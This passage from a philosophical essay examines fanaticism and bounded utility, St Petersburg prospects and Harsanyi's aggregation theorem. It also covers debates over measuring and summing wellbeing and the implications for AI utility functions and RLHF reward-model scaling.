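Policy 1 offers a trillion times as many lives as Policy 2 at a trillion times the chance, so it seems far better. But if we also count lives in a galaxy that neither policy affects, Policy 1 offers a probability *p* of a very large total population, while Policy 2 offers a slightly higher probability, *p* + *q*, of a smaller one. In at least one such case, a timid theory implies that, because of those unaffected lives, Policy 1 is not better.

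### Wilkinson's defence of accepting the trades

Wilkinson thinks we should accept recklessness, which he calls "Fanaticism". He admits that this is counterintuitive but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, people often treat even a 1% risk as if it were zero.

Wilkinson's arguments do not assume expected value theory. One of them uses "Scale Independence", the principle that multiplying the value of every outcome in two prospects by the same positive number does not change their ranking. The function *T*/(*T* + 100) violates this principle. Under it, an even chance of three lives or none is better than one life for certain, but an even chance of 3,000 or none is worse than 1,000 for certain. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent, because each identical life adds the same value however many there are. Someone who accepts a bound could reply that two equal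 additions of value need not justify equal risks.

We could keep Scale Independence and still reject Fanaticism, but then tiny differences in probability would matter enormously. There would be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no number of lives at the lower probability would be better than a single life at the higher one.

Wilkinson's "Indology Objection" concerns people who died long ago. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of lives is never better than saving one life for certain. Suppose also that we are extremely uncertain how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, with some probability of totals very far above or below our best guess. For any total amount of good in the history of the world, saving one life brings the world up to that total only if it would otherwise fall short by one life or less. The gamble, if its prize is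 large enough, does so in one in a million of all the cases in which the world would otherwise fall short. With enough uncertainty about the past, the gamble gives a higher chance of reaching any given total, so it is better by stochastic dominance.

But if archaeologists discovered exactly how much good there had been, we would be comparing the original options with the same known amount added to each. Wilkinson assumes that adding a known amount to both options doesn't change their ranking, so the gamble would no longer be better. Anyone who rejects Fanaticism would therefore have to prefer the gamble today while knowing that learning the amount would change her mind, whatever the amount was.

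### The St Petersburg prospect

If value has no upper limit, a prospect can be better than every outcome it could have. For example, we might toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and create 2 good lives if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of lives (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4, and so on), so that number is infinite. According to *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an encyclopedia entry, Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the problem in 1713.

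Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, even one that rejects expected utility theory, allows a prospect that is better than every outcome it could have. To construct one, we choose a series of prizes that grow so fast that a 1/2ⁿ chance of the nth prize is better than the previous prize for certain, and then offer a game with a 1/2ⁿ chance of each. If the prizes are numbers of lives, the game is certain to yield a finite number, yet it is better than any finite number for certain. Suppose we play the game twice, independently. The two games are equally good before we play, but however the second turns out, we would rather have the first game than that result.

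Such prospects also violate continuity. Four good lives are better than none, and the St Petersburg prospect is better than four, so continuity requires that some small enough chance of the St Petersburg prospect, with no lives otherwise, be worse than four lives for certain. But any chance of it, however small, has an infinite expectation and is therefore better. Utility can be unbounded if every prospect has finitely many outcomes, but not if continuity also covers prospects like this one.

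An infinite good would cause the same problem. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a thousand lives for certain, the same chance of an infinite prize is better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite value. They become increasingly certain that the research will fail, but never completely certain, so they never stop.

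### Goodsell's conflict with the principle of personal good

The St Petersburg prospect also creates a problem for the principle of personal good. *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) gives an example in which only Ann and Bob exist, and their total wellbeing determines how good an outcome is.

| Prospect I | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
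| Bob | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

| Prospect II | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | … |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | … |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | … |

In Prospect II, Ann's chance of 2 is ¼ + ⅛ + …, or ½. Her chance of 4 is ¼ and her chance of 8 is ⅛. These are the same chances she has in Prospect I, and the same is true for Bob. If how good a prospect is for a person depends only on her chances, the two prospects are equally good for both people, and so equally good overall. But Prospect I has a ½ chance of a total of 4, a ¼ chance of 8 and a ⅛ chance of 16, while Prospect II has the same chances of 6, 10 and 18, so Prospect II is better by stochastic dominance.

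We could avoid this by limiting how well a single life can go, but Goodsell gives another case in which every life is equally good. Coin tosses determine a number *n*, as in the St Petersburg game, and God then presses a red or a blue button at random. Someone on Saturn has already set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people there. We must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. If we choose red, exactly one of the two groups will exist. If we choose blue, there is a 50% chance that both groups will exist and a 50% chance that neither will.

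Every possible person has the same chance of existing whichever button is pressed. But if the lives are good, red is better. Red gives a ½ chance of 2 lives, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. Blue gives the same chances, except that it gives no lives where red gives 2. Goodsell keeps stochastic dominance and rejects "Anteriority", the principle that prospects are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chances. A version of Anteriority restricted to prospects involving finitely many possible people avoids the buttons case but still conflicts with total utilitarianism in the case of Ann and Bob.

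### Is separability still a reason to reject a bound?

In Goodsell's case, we should choose red only because of what someone did on Saturn, so the case also casts doubt on separability. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) proves that if the number of happy lives is all that matters, separability for all prospects is inconsistent with stochastic dominance. So we cannot reject a bound just because it makes distant lives relevant, since they are sometimes relevant without a bound too.

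We could apply separability only to prospects with finitely many outcomes. That version is consistent with stochastic dominance, and Beckstead and Thomas need nothing stronger for their argument about the distant galaxy. But the reason for accepting separability was that lives we can't affect seem irrelevant, and they seem just as irrelevant when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

Russell finds a similar flaw in the Indology Objection. It relies on Wilkinson's principle that one option is not better than another if we know it would not be better once we learned more. But suppose we play two independent St Petersburg games, and the second has slightly larger prizes. Once we learn the second game's result, we know its prize is finite, so it is not better than the first game. The principle then implies that the second game was not better to begin with, but stochastic dominance implies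 that it was. Recklessness allows such games, so someone who accepts stochastic dominance cannot use this principle to defend recklessness.

Russell also describes a bounded view that keeps separability between regions. We give what happens nearby and what happens far away separate bounded values, and rank prospects by the expected sum of the two. Suppose a region with *T* good lives has value *T*/(*T* + 100), and there are 100 good lives here and 10,000 far away. Losing all the lives here would lower the sum by 0.5, while adding any number of lives far away would raise it by less than 0.01. This view avoids recklessness and satisfies stochastic dominance, but it makes how much a life counts depend on where the person lives.

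## Does utility measure how much better one thing is than another?

Utility can be bounded even if goodness is not. If utility is *T*/(*T* + 100), each additional good life adds less utility than the one before. This may be because later lives add less good, or because every life adds the same amount of good but it is bad to take risks with large amounts of it. The axioms are compatible with both explanations, since they only concern which prospects are better than which.

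The same choice arises for a single person. Bernoulli's hypothesis is that a prospect is as good for a person as her expected wellbeing in it, and this rules out the second explanation. Broome named it after Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote about the St Petersburg paradox in 1738. Bernoulli showed that expected utility theory allows $100 for certain to be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. But he seems to have assumed that risk to the benefit a person gets from money is neutral. He called this benefit *emolumentum* in Latin, which a 1954 translation rendered as "utility". Broome thinks it is an easy next step to allow that risk to wellbeing can be bad too, though apparently nobody took that step for two centuries.

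### Why the axioms do not imply the hypothesis

Suppose 4 units of wellbeing for certain are exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of 16 units or 0. If we give 0 units a utility of 0 and 16 units a utility of 4, then 4 units must have a utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. In all three cases, utility is the square root of wellbeing.

| Ann's wellbeing | Utility | Step up in wellbeing | Step up in utility |
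|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 2 |

Ranking all of Ann's prospects by the expected square root of her wellbeing satisfies every axiom. But it contradicts Bernoulli's hypothesis, because it makes the gamble, which has an expected wellbeing of 8, only as good as 4 units for certain. So the axioms do not imply the hypothesis. The hypothesis is true exactly when utility rises in a straight line with wellbeing, so that *u*(*w*) = *aw* + *b* for some positive *a*. If utility did so with the same end points, 4 units of wellbeing would have a utility of 1.

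We can explain Ann's case in two ways. If the wellbeing scale is right, moving from 4 to 16 benefits her three times as much as moving from 0 to 4. The gamble's possible gain is then three times its possible loss, and the gamble is no better than the safe option because risk to wellbeing is bad. Alternatively, the scale is wrong, and the outcome we labelled "4" is really halfway between the other two. Both explanations fit the same ranking of Ann's prospects, so we cannot use the ranking to choose between them.

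Broome finds Bernoulli's hypothesis implausible at first sight. Suppose that how good a day is for someone is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. One hour for certain may still seem better than an even chance of two hours or none. If it is better, someone who accepts the hypothesis must say that the second hour adds less good than the first. Broome reports that the hypothesis damaged expected utility theory's reputation among economists in the early twentieth century, before von Neumann and Morgenstern revived the theory. Their axioms do not support the hypothesis, although von Neumann and Morgenstern did not make this clear.

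### Did Harsanyi add up wellbeing?

Arrow observed that a squared scale would do just as well, and concluded in 1951 that the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale had no special ethical significance. He was especially concerned with choices between policies that involve no uncertainty. If we used the scale for these, "the tastes of individuals for gambling" would govern how a society distributes its income.

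When we start from betterness, people's tastes for gambling no longer matter, but a version of Arrow's worry remains. How bad it is for Ann to face a risk would still help determine how to divide goods between her and Bob when neither faces any risk.

Harsanyi disagreed with Arrow. He argued in 1975 that a person's utility function indicates how much importance she assigns to her various goals, as well as her attitude to risk. Broome thinks the double use of "utility" misled Harsanyi into treating a number that represents preferences as a measure of subjective importance. But a person might be indifferent between a safe option and a gamble because of how much each outcome matters to her, because she dislikes gambling, or both.

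Amartya Sen and John Weymark applied this objection to Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem makes general good a sum of individual utilities, whereas utilitarians say it is a sum of individual wellbeing. As Greaves explains, Sen and Weymark accept that utility and wellbeing put outcomes in the same order, but they say Harsanyi gives no reason to think the ratios between differences in utility match those between differences in wellbeing. In Ann's case, the ratio between the two steps is 1 to 1 in utility and 3 to 1 in wellbeing.

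Weymark added that even summing people's utilities, as Harsanyi's formula does, depends on an arbitrary choice. If general utility is the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, we can replace each person's utility with its square. General utility is then the sum of the square roots of the new numbers. The ranking of prospects is the same, but the formula no longer adds the individual utilities themselves.

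Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing an elaborate "camouflage operation", in which we choose policies exactly as utilitarians do but disguise this by refusing to call people's utilities their welfare. This misses Sen's point, which was to ask whether the policies that maximise total utility also maximise total wellbeing. If they do not, someone who chooses them is not a utilitarian in the original sense.

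### One ranking, two descriptions

If Harsanyi's three premises are true, we treat people impartially, and each person's utility is the square root of their wellbeing on the original scale, then general good is the sum of those square roots. The table compares the original scale with a new one, on which a person's wellbeing is the square root of the old number.

| | Original scale | Total | New scale | Total |
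|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | Ann 16, Bob 0 | 16 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | 4 |
| Distribution 2 | Ann 8, Bob 8 | 16 | Ann 2.83, Bob 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Distribution 3 | Ann 4, Bob 4 | 8 | Ann 2, Bob 2 | 4 |

Distribution 2 is the best, and the other two are equally good. On the original scale, this ranking is prioritarian. Moving from Distribution 1 to Distribution 2 takes 8 units from Ann and gives 8 to Bob, and it is an improvement because Bob is worse off. On the new scale, the ranking is utilitarian. The same move takes 1.17 units from Ann and gives 2.83 to Bob, so it is an improvement because he gains more than she loses.

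Moving from Distribution 1 to Distribution 3 makes things neither better nor worse. The prioritarian says Ann loses 12 units and Bob gains 4, but his gain counts for three times as much per unit. The utilitarian says Ann loses 2 units and Bob gains 2.

So the prioritarian and the utilitarian agree about every distribution and gamble, and disagree only about how large the gains and losses are. Broome concludes that, given Harsanyi's theorem, they differ only about how to measure wellbeing. His conclusion applies only to prioritarians who accept all three premises. Rabinowicz, who rejects the principle of personal good, disagrees with utilitarians about which prospects are better, and no change of scale removes that disagreement.

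### What is an amount of good?

To choose between the scales, we need to know what it means for one amount of wellbeing to be greater than another. Broome suggests that the greater amount is the one that counts for more when we weigh the two against each other to determine overall value.

We weigh amounts of wellbeing in this way whenever we evaluate a gamble. Suppose that outcome *x* is better for Ann than *y*, that *y* is better for her than *z*, and that *y* for certain is better for her than an even chance of *x* or *z*. Compared with *y*, the gamble offers a possible gain, *x*, and a possible loss, *z*. Since the gamble is worse overall, the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain. On Broome's suggestion, the difference in wellbeing between *y* and *z* is therefore greater than the difference between *x* and *y*. The same is true of the differences in utility, because *u*(*y*)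 is more than the average of *u*(*x*) and *u*(*z*), and so is closer to *u*(*x*) than to *u*(*z*). If we repeat this for many gambles, we find that utility measures wellbeing.

Broome admits that the argument is weak as it stands, because it ignores the possibility that the gamble is worse simply because risk is bad. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem makes it much stronger. Suppose Ann has 4 units on the original scale and Bob has 0, and we can either raise Ann to 16 or raise Bob to 4. The results are Distribution 1 and Distribution 3, which are equally good. So the step from 0 to 4 again counts for exactly as much as the step from 4 to 16, though now the two steps belong to different people and nobody faces a risk. The badness of risk cannot directly explain why the steps count equally here. (Broome's argument about time extends the same pattern to benefits in different years of one life.)

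If the two steps count equally in every context where we weigh them, it is natural to call them the same size. Utilitarians need only say that the steps are equal, while a prioritarian who keeps the original scale has to say that risk to wellbeing is bad, that inequality is bad, and that one curved function happens to describe both.

The prioritarian can reply that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises can already explain this match, because the premises guarantee that risk and inequality are bad to the same degree. She can also object that Broome's account of amounts makes prioritarianism impossible to state. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits of the same size count for more when they go to people who are worse off, but on Broome's account "the same size" just means "counts for the same".

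I think this is a serious drawback of Broome's account, but prioritarians still have to explain what makes Ann's step three times as large as Bob's if it doesn't count for more when she and Bob compete for a benefit or when she faces a gamble. Broome doesn't claim to have ruled out an answer. He says prioritarians are responsible for providing some other analysis of quantities of wellbeing.

### Did "wellbeing" ever have a definite scale?

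Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She thinks Sen and Weymark assumed that "wellbeing" already referred to a quantity with a definite scale, which utility might or might not match.

She suggests that Harsanyi and Sen may have talked past each other because they disagreed about what gives a concept its content. Harsanyi was perhaps an "operationalist", someone who thinks a concept has definite content only if there is a procedure for measuring it. We can measure utility from a person's choices among gambles, but there is no obvious way to measure a separate scale of wellbeing. Sen seems to have been a "primitivist", someone who thinks we can simply grasp some concepts by intuition. In an imaginary dialogue he wrote, one character complains that he can't relate the other's welfare numbers to any observed behaviour, and the other replies that the numbers reflect his own introspection.

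Greaves rejects both positions. Operationalism is too strict, because "mass" is meaningful even though physicists cannot measure mass without relying on other theoretical notions such as force. Primitivism is too lenient. Someone who asks whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before, has not asked a definite question, even if they insist that they could answer it by introspection.

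She herself thinks that "wellbeing" was indeterminate between several scales, at least before the 1940s. She compares it with asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. A cube with sides twice as long has four times the surface area and eight times the volume. Length, area and volume all put cubic packages in the same order, but the ordinary use of "big" does not determine which of them "twice as big" refers to. Similarly, people could say which lives were better without having settled how much better they were.

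When a word is indeterminate in this way, we can choose one of its possible meanings. Relativity theory distinguishes an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, and Newton's followers had used "mass" without distinguishing them. A physicist who now reserves the word for rest mass makes it more precise without changing the subject. Greaves thinks Harsanyi should have said he was making "wellbeing" more precise in the same way, by choosing a scale that matches utility. If its premises are true, his theorem then shows that general good is a weighted sum of people's wellbeing.

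This dispute is about more than Harsanyi's right to use a word. If "wellbeing" had definitely referred to a scale that does not match utility, such as the original scale in Ann's case, Harsanyi's premises would have refuted utilitarianism, even in its weighted form, because a weighted sum of square roots ranks distributions differently from any weighted sum of the original numbers.

### Where could a rival scale come from?

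We can easily produce rival scales by squaring utility or transforming it in some other way. Greaves looks for a scale that we could define without mentioning utility, and knows of only three attempts to do so.

- If wellbeing is happiness, we could count the steps between two states of happiness. Two states are then ten units apart if there are nine distinct levels between them. This requires the number of levels between any two states to be finite.
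- Happiness might depend on some physical quantity in the brain, such as how often neurons of a certain type fire, and we could use that quantity as the scale.
- If the goodness of a life were separable into components such as health, education and housing, it would be a sum of terms, and the sum would determine a scale. But Greaves does not find separability plausible for these components.

The first two scales may have little to do with how much a change matters. There could be far more distinct levels between two very happy states than between two unhappy ones, even if we would ordinarily call the two differences about equal. Utility comes from comparisons of how good prospects are, so it must have some connection with how much the differences between outcomes matter. Greaves tentatively concludes that "wellbeing" either already matched utility or was indeterminate between utility and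 other scales, and that the dispute between Harsanyi and his critics is about the meaning of a word.

Her conclusion is less convincing if we can make firm judgements about differences in wellbeing. She accepts some herself, for example that a hundred dollars would benefit a person more if she were poor than if she were comfortably off. If we were equally sure that moving from 4 to 16 benefits Ann more than moving from 0 to 4, we would have to reject any scale that made the two steps equal. But it is hard to make such a judgement without relying on which risks or sacrifices the benefit would be worth, and utility already represents those comparisons.

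### Starting with a utilitarian ranking

Sen had objected that Harsanyi's theorem provides "no independent concept of individual utilities" to add up. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, respond by adding one. They imagine a classical utilitarian who, before considering risk, assigns each person a level of wellbeing in each outcome and ranks outcomes by total wellbeing. At this stage, the levels she assigns to each person only have to rank the outcomes in the same order as that person's utilities do.

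Their main assumption is that she can extend her ranking to uncertain prospects in a way that satisfies expected utility theory and treats prospects as equally good if they are equally good for everyone. They prove that her wellbeing numbers must then match people's utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Ann's case shows why. Suppose the utilitarian uses the original scale, on which 4 for certain is as good for each person as an even chance of 16 or 0. Her ranking is impartial, so any such extension would make (16, 0) as good as (4, 4), as the coin toss between (16, 0) and (0, 16) showed earlier. But she ranks (16, 0) higher, because its total is 16 and the total of (4, 4) is 8. She therefore cannot keep her ranking of outcomes and extend it in the required way.

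To see why this holds in general, let *x* be Ann's wellbeing and *y* Bob's. General utility depends only on the total, so we can write it as *f*(*x* + *y*). By Harsanyi's theorem, it is also a sum of one term for each person:

*f*(*x* + *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*),

where *g* is Ann's utility multiplied by her weight and *h* is Bob's multiplied by his. Giving an extra amount *d* to Ann produces the same total as giving it to Bob, so

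*g*(*x* + *d*) − *g*(*x*) = *h*(*y* + *d*) − *h*(*y*).

*x* does not appear on the right-hand side, so an extra *d* adds the same amount to Ann's utility whatever level she starts from. If her utility is continuous, it must therefore rise in a straight line with her wellbeing. Fleurbaey and Mongin's full proof requires people's wellbeing to vary without gaps, and its main version also requires each person's wellbeing to vary independently of everyone else's.

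They also show that any other general ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's premises must follow a weighted sum of the same wellbeing numbers. The weights may be unequal, which they acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

Fleurbaey and Mongin could have reached Bernoulli's hypothesis more directly by assuming that an even gamble is worth taking whenever its possible gain in wellbeing exceeds its possible loss. They reject this assumption as question-begging. But their own assumption is false whenever Bernoulli's hypothesis is false, as Ann's case shows. Someone who thinks that risk to wellbeing is bad will therefore deny that the utilitarian can extend her ranking. A prioritarian could run the same test on a ranking of outcomes by the sum of the square roots of wellbeing. If she could extend that ranking in the required way, she would find that utility matches the square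 root of wellbeing.

So the result implies that utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's premises must also accept Bernoulli's hypothesis, but it gives nobody else a reason to become a utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin do not claim that it does. They aim to answer Sen, and they note that people can still reject the premises. Greaves instead objects that their approach assumes the classical utilitarian's numbers already had a definite meaning independent of utility, which she denies.

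### Can we add one person's wellbeing to another's?

Even if utility measures differences in wellbeing, there may be no such thing as a *sum* of wellbeing. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) compares wellbeing with temperature. If two rooms are each at 2 degrees Celsius, it makes no sense to add their temperatures and get 4 degrees. We can add the amounts by which they are above freezing, but those are differences in temperature. In the same way, a scale with an arbitrary zero lets us add people's gains and losses, but not their levels of wellbeing.

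The choice of zero makes no practical difference when the same people exist in every outcome, because moving the zero changes every total by the same amount and so leaves their order the same. Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* that, in this case, the total of the numbers represents the total of people's good. Nebel replies that the order of the totals depends only on gains and losses, so it does not show that people's levels of good have a total.

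Where zero is set matters when we compare the totals of populations that differ in size. Two people at level 1 have a lower total than one person at level 3. If we add 5 to every level, the totals become 12 and 8, and the order reverses. We could choose a level to call zero, but Nebel points out that calling a temperature zero does not make it the absence of temperature.

Length has a natural zero because we can lay two rods end to end and their lengths add up. Nebel asks whether we can combine the things that have wellbeing in a similar way, and he considers several candidates. The combination would have to satisfy several conditions. For example, if *a* is at least as good as *b*, then *a* combined with *c* must be at least as good as *b* combined with *c*. Enough small differences must also add up to more than any large one.

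- *Parts of lives.* We could join two parts into a longer life, so that the sum of Ann's and Bob's wellbeing is the value of a life made up of parts as good as both of theirs. But then the order of the parts could not matter, contrary to the view that it is better for a life to improve. A long enough series of barely worthwhile moments would also be better than any wonderful life.
- *Populations.* We could put two groups of people together and ask how good the combined population is. This gives a sum only if total utilitarianism is true, so egalitarians who also care about total wellbeing could not use it. If we ask instead how much wellbeing the population contains, we assume that there are sums from the start.
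- *Whole lives in sequence.* We could imagine one person living Ann's life and then Bob's, with no memory of the first. It is unclear whether that is possible. It also implies that living the same good life over and over would be better each time, which someone with a good life might reasonably deny.
- *Facts about what is good for someone.* We could list the basic facts that make Ann's life and Bob's life good or bad, find equally good facts that could all be true of one person without affecting one another's value, and combine those. This allows for the shape of a life, because "her life improves" can be one of the facts. But if the most important goods depend on how the parts of a life fit together, there may be no suitable facts to combine.

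Nebel says he is unsure whether there is a sum of wellbeing, and argues only that philosophers cannot take it for granted. Harsanyi's theorem does not need such a sum, since it concerns a fixed population and adds up numbers that represent betterness. Total utilitarianism does seem to need one to compare populations of different sizes.

### What may depend on the unit?

A prioritarian who has found a scale of wellbeing still has to deal with its arbitrary unit. Her ranking of distributions must not change if she switches to another unit. Many economists have inferred from this that multiplying everyone's wellbeing by the same positive number never changes which distribution is better. Adler accepts this principle, and Nebel (2021) examines it in *Utils and Shmutils*.

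The sum of square roots satisfies the principle, because multiplying every level by 4 doubles the sum. But negative numbers have no real square roots, so the formula is undefined for lives that are worse than neutral for the people living them. Nebel shows that no continuous prioritarian view can satisfy the principle if levels can be both positive and negative.

His proof begins with four people at 0. Continuity implies that there is some loss *l* for which (1, −*l*, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). The principle then implies that (2, −2*l*, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). If we share the gain and the loss with the other two people, we get (1, −*l*, 1, −*l*), which is more equal and therefore better. But we can also reach this distribution by making the original neutral change twice, once for each pair of people, so separability implies that it is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which is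 a contradiction.

The principle also excludes critical-level views. Suppose the critical level is 5. Adding someone with a wellbeing of 1 makes things worse, but if we multiply everyone's level by ten, she has 10 and adding her makes things better. Views that give priority only to people below some threshold fail for a similar reason. If the threshold is 50, (45, 45) is better than (60, 30), but doubling everyone's level gives (90, 90) and (120, 60), which are equally good because everyone is above the threshold and the totals are the same.

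Nebel thinks the principle wrongly treats two ways of doubling a number as the same. We can halve the unit, which leaves everyone's life as it was, or we can make everyone's life twice as good. Only the change of unit should be irrelevant to the ranking. To distinguish them, he treats a level of wellbeing as a quantity with a unit, such as 5 "utils", rather than a bare number. If one util equals ten "shmutils", a critical level of 5 utils is also a critical level of 50 shmutils, so the choice of unit makes no difference.

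He illustrates this with trees that start at the same height and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for a year and another for two years, while Bob grows both of his for a year and nine months. Bob's trees are taller on average. If all four trees grow for twelve times as long, Ann's are taller on average. Multiplying the times by twelve reverses the order, yet nobody would conclude that a year is the only correct unit of time. The formula for a tree's height includes its doubling time, which we can express in months just as well.

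A prioritarian can therefore use a function such as −*e*^(−λ*w*), which works for negative levels too. The constant λ has a numerical value that changes with the unit of *w*, so that λ*w* is always a pure number. But she has to assume that such a constant exists and decide how large it is. Nebel compares it with the gravitational constant in physics, and thinks an attractive enough ethical theory could justify assuming it.

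If Harsanyi's premises are true, the same constant also determines how cautious we should be with one person's wellbeing. Suppose λ is set so that *e*^(−λ*w*) halves with every 4 units of wellbeing. An even chance of 16 or 0 is then as good for Ann as about 3.65 for certain, close to the 4 that the square root gave. The two functions differ more at higher stakes. Under the square root, an even chance of 64 or 0 is as good as 16 for certain. Under the new function, it is as good as slightly less than 4 for certain. The same is true if 64 is replaced with any larger amount, because the new function has an upper bound.

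## What would a utility function for an AI's moral objective mean?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to choose between treatment plans, and the designers want it to maximise the expected value of a utility function. The function could represent any of three things:

- *People's preferences.* A plan scores higher if the people affected prefer it. Physiotherapy would then score well for Ann, the dancer who doesn't know what a stiff knee would do to her career.
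- *People's moral judgements.* A plan scores higher if people judge it morally better. Someone can have firm views about who should get a kidney even if she will never need one.
- *Betterness.* A plan scores higher if it really is better, whatever anyone prefers or judges.

All three functions can satisfy the axioms and still rank the plans differently.

The designers need a view of which prospects are better before they can write down the third function, because the axioms don't supply one. If one designer thinks 4 healthy years each for Ann and Bob is better than an even chance of 10 each or none, and another thinks it is worse, they will write different functions, and each system will calculate that its own designer was right. That result can't justify the attitudes to risk and inequality that the designer built into the function.

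*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) takes the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. It treats only the ranking as basic, and the reward and value functions as representations of that ranking.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. They say that preferences miss much of the content of human values, that utility functions ignore incommensurable values, and that rationality does not require anyone to maximise expected utility. They would align a system with norms that the people concerned have agreed on for its social role, such as that of an assistant. Their first objection does not affect a function that represents betterness, but the second does, because goods can be hard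 to rank whether or not anyone has preferences about them. Norms for a role could also apply alongside a betterness ranking. For example, a hospital's system might have to keep a patient's records private even when disclosing them would be slightly better overall.

### Harsanyi's theorem as a design argument

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a hypothetical "Friendly AI" that acts for all of humanity. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew and understood more. The post argues that if people and the AI all satisfy the axioms, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Otherwise it will sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less than another. The post therefore opposes adding a term for equality, since risk aversion is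 already part of each person's utilities.

One commenter objected with an example about bargaining. Agent A gets a utility of 1 if most of the universe becomes paperclips, and B gets 1 if most of it becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A system that must not lower either agent's expected utility can't choose paperclips, which would leave B with 0, or staples, which would leave A with 0. But it can toss a coin, which gives each agent 0.5. It must therefore rank the toss above both possible results, which violates independence, as in Diamond's kidney case.

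Another participant suggested tossing the coin before building the system, then giving the system either paperclips or staples as its only goal, depending on the result. The finished system would satisfy the axioms. But, as the first commenter replied, its utility function would not represent the two agents' joint preference for a coin toss.

The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Pitis suggests using the system's own probabilities for everyone, while acknowledging that the resulting "ideal" preferences may differ from those people express. If Ann is too optimistic about surgery, the system would consider what she would prefer if she knew the true odds. This makes the first kind of function more like the third.

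### Where does a reward model get its scale?

Companies often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce replies to which the reward model gives a high reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, want the reward to be the average of all users' utilities, and cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding them. They note in a footnote that their utilities are defined over outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem's are defined over lotteries.

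This difference matters because Harsanyi's utilities get their scale from gambles, while a reward model gets its scale from noise. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that people choose whichever reply has the higher utility after a random error is added to each. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

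A utility difference of 1 means that people choose the better reply about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

We can apply this to Ann's knee by supposing that people choose a full recovery over a stiff knee in 95% of comparisons, and a stiff knee over lasting pain in 99%. The table shows the utilities that fit these figures under two assumptions about the errors.

| Assumed errors | Full recovery minus stiff knee | Stiff knee minus lasting pain | Stiff knee on a scale from 0 to 1 |
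|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 2.94 | 4.60 | 0.61 |
| Normal | 1.64 | 2.33 | 0.59 |

If surgery has a 60% chance of success, a system that maximises expected reward will choose physiotherapy under the first assumption and surgery under the second, even though nobody has said what risk is worth taking. More data might show which distribution fits people's errors better, but the right answer for Ann could still be either 0.7 or 0.5.

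People can also be very consistent about differences that hardly matter. If they choose $11 over $10 in 99.9% of comparisons, the Gumbel model gives the extra dollar a value of 6.9, more than twice the gap between a full recovery and a stiff knee. People do sometimes make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the method works only if the error rate tracks the stakes exactly. Asking people to compare gambles would be more direct.

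The scale matters even when the result of every reply is certain, because a language model chooses its replies at random. Training usually maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the trained model, the probability of each reply is its original probability multiplied by e^(u/γ), where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If three replies were equally likely at first, γ is 1, and the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the model gives the best reply about 67% of the time. Squaring the rewards keeps their order but raises the figure to 94%. Aouad and colleagues note that two reward functions that rank replies in the same order do not in general produce the same trained models, though they do when there is no penalty.

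### Consistent people count for more

A single reward function fitted to many people's choices can also rank an option above one with higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues illustrate this with two types of user. In a version of their example, option 1 is worth 1 to 70% of users and −9 to the other 30%, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The average utility of option 1 is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. But users of the first type choose it 73% of the time and users of the second type almost never do, so it is chosen in 51.2% of comparisons. A single reward function fitted to these choices gives option 1 a value of about 0.05, and so ranks it above the alternative.

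Their "sign estimator" fits the reward function differently, so that it predicts the more common choice in as many comparisons as possible. They prove that this recovers the order of average utilities when users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The utilities in the two-type example are not symmetric, and the sign estimator would also favour option 1 because users choose it in most comparisons.

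They tested the method on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini used survey answers from real people to estimate how likely each simulated person was to prefer one reply to another, across 43,834 pairs. With the sign estimator, the share of pairs ranked differently from the average utility fell from about 12% to 8%. The "true" utilities came from fitting the simulated people's choice probabilities, so the test shows how well the method recovers an average on the noise-based scale, but not whether that scale measures anyone's good.

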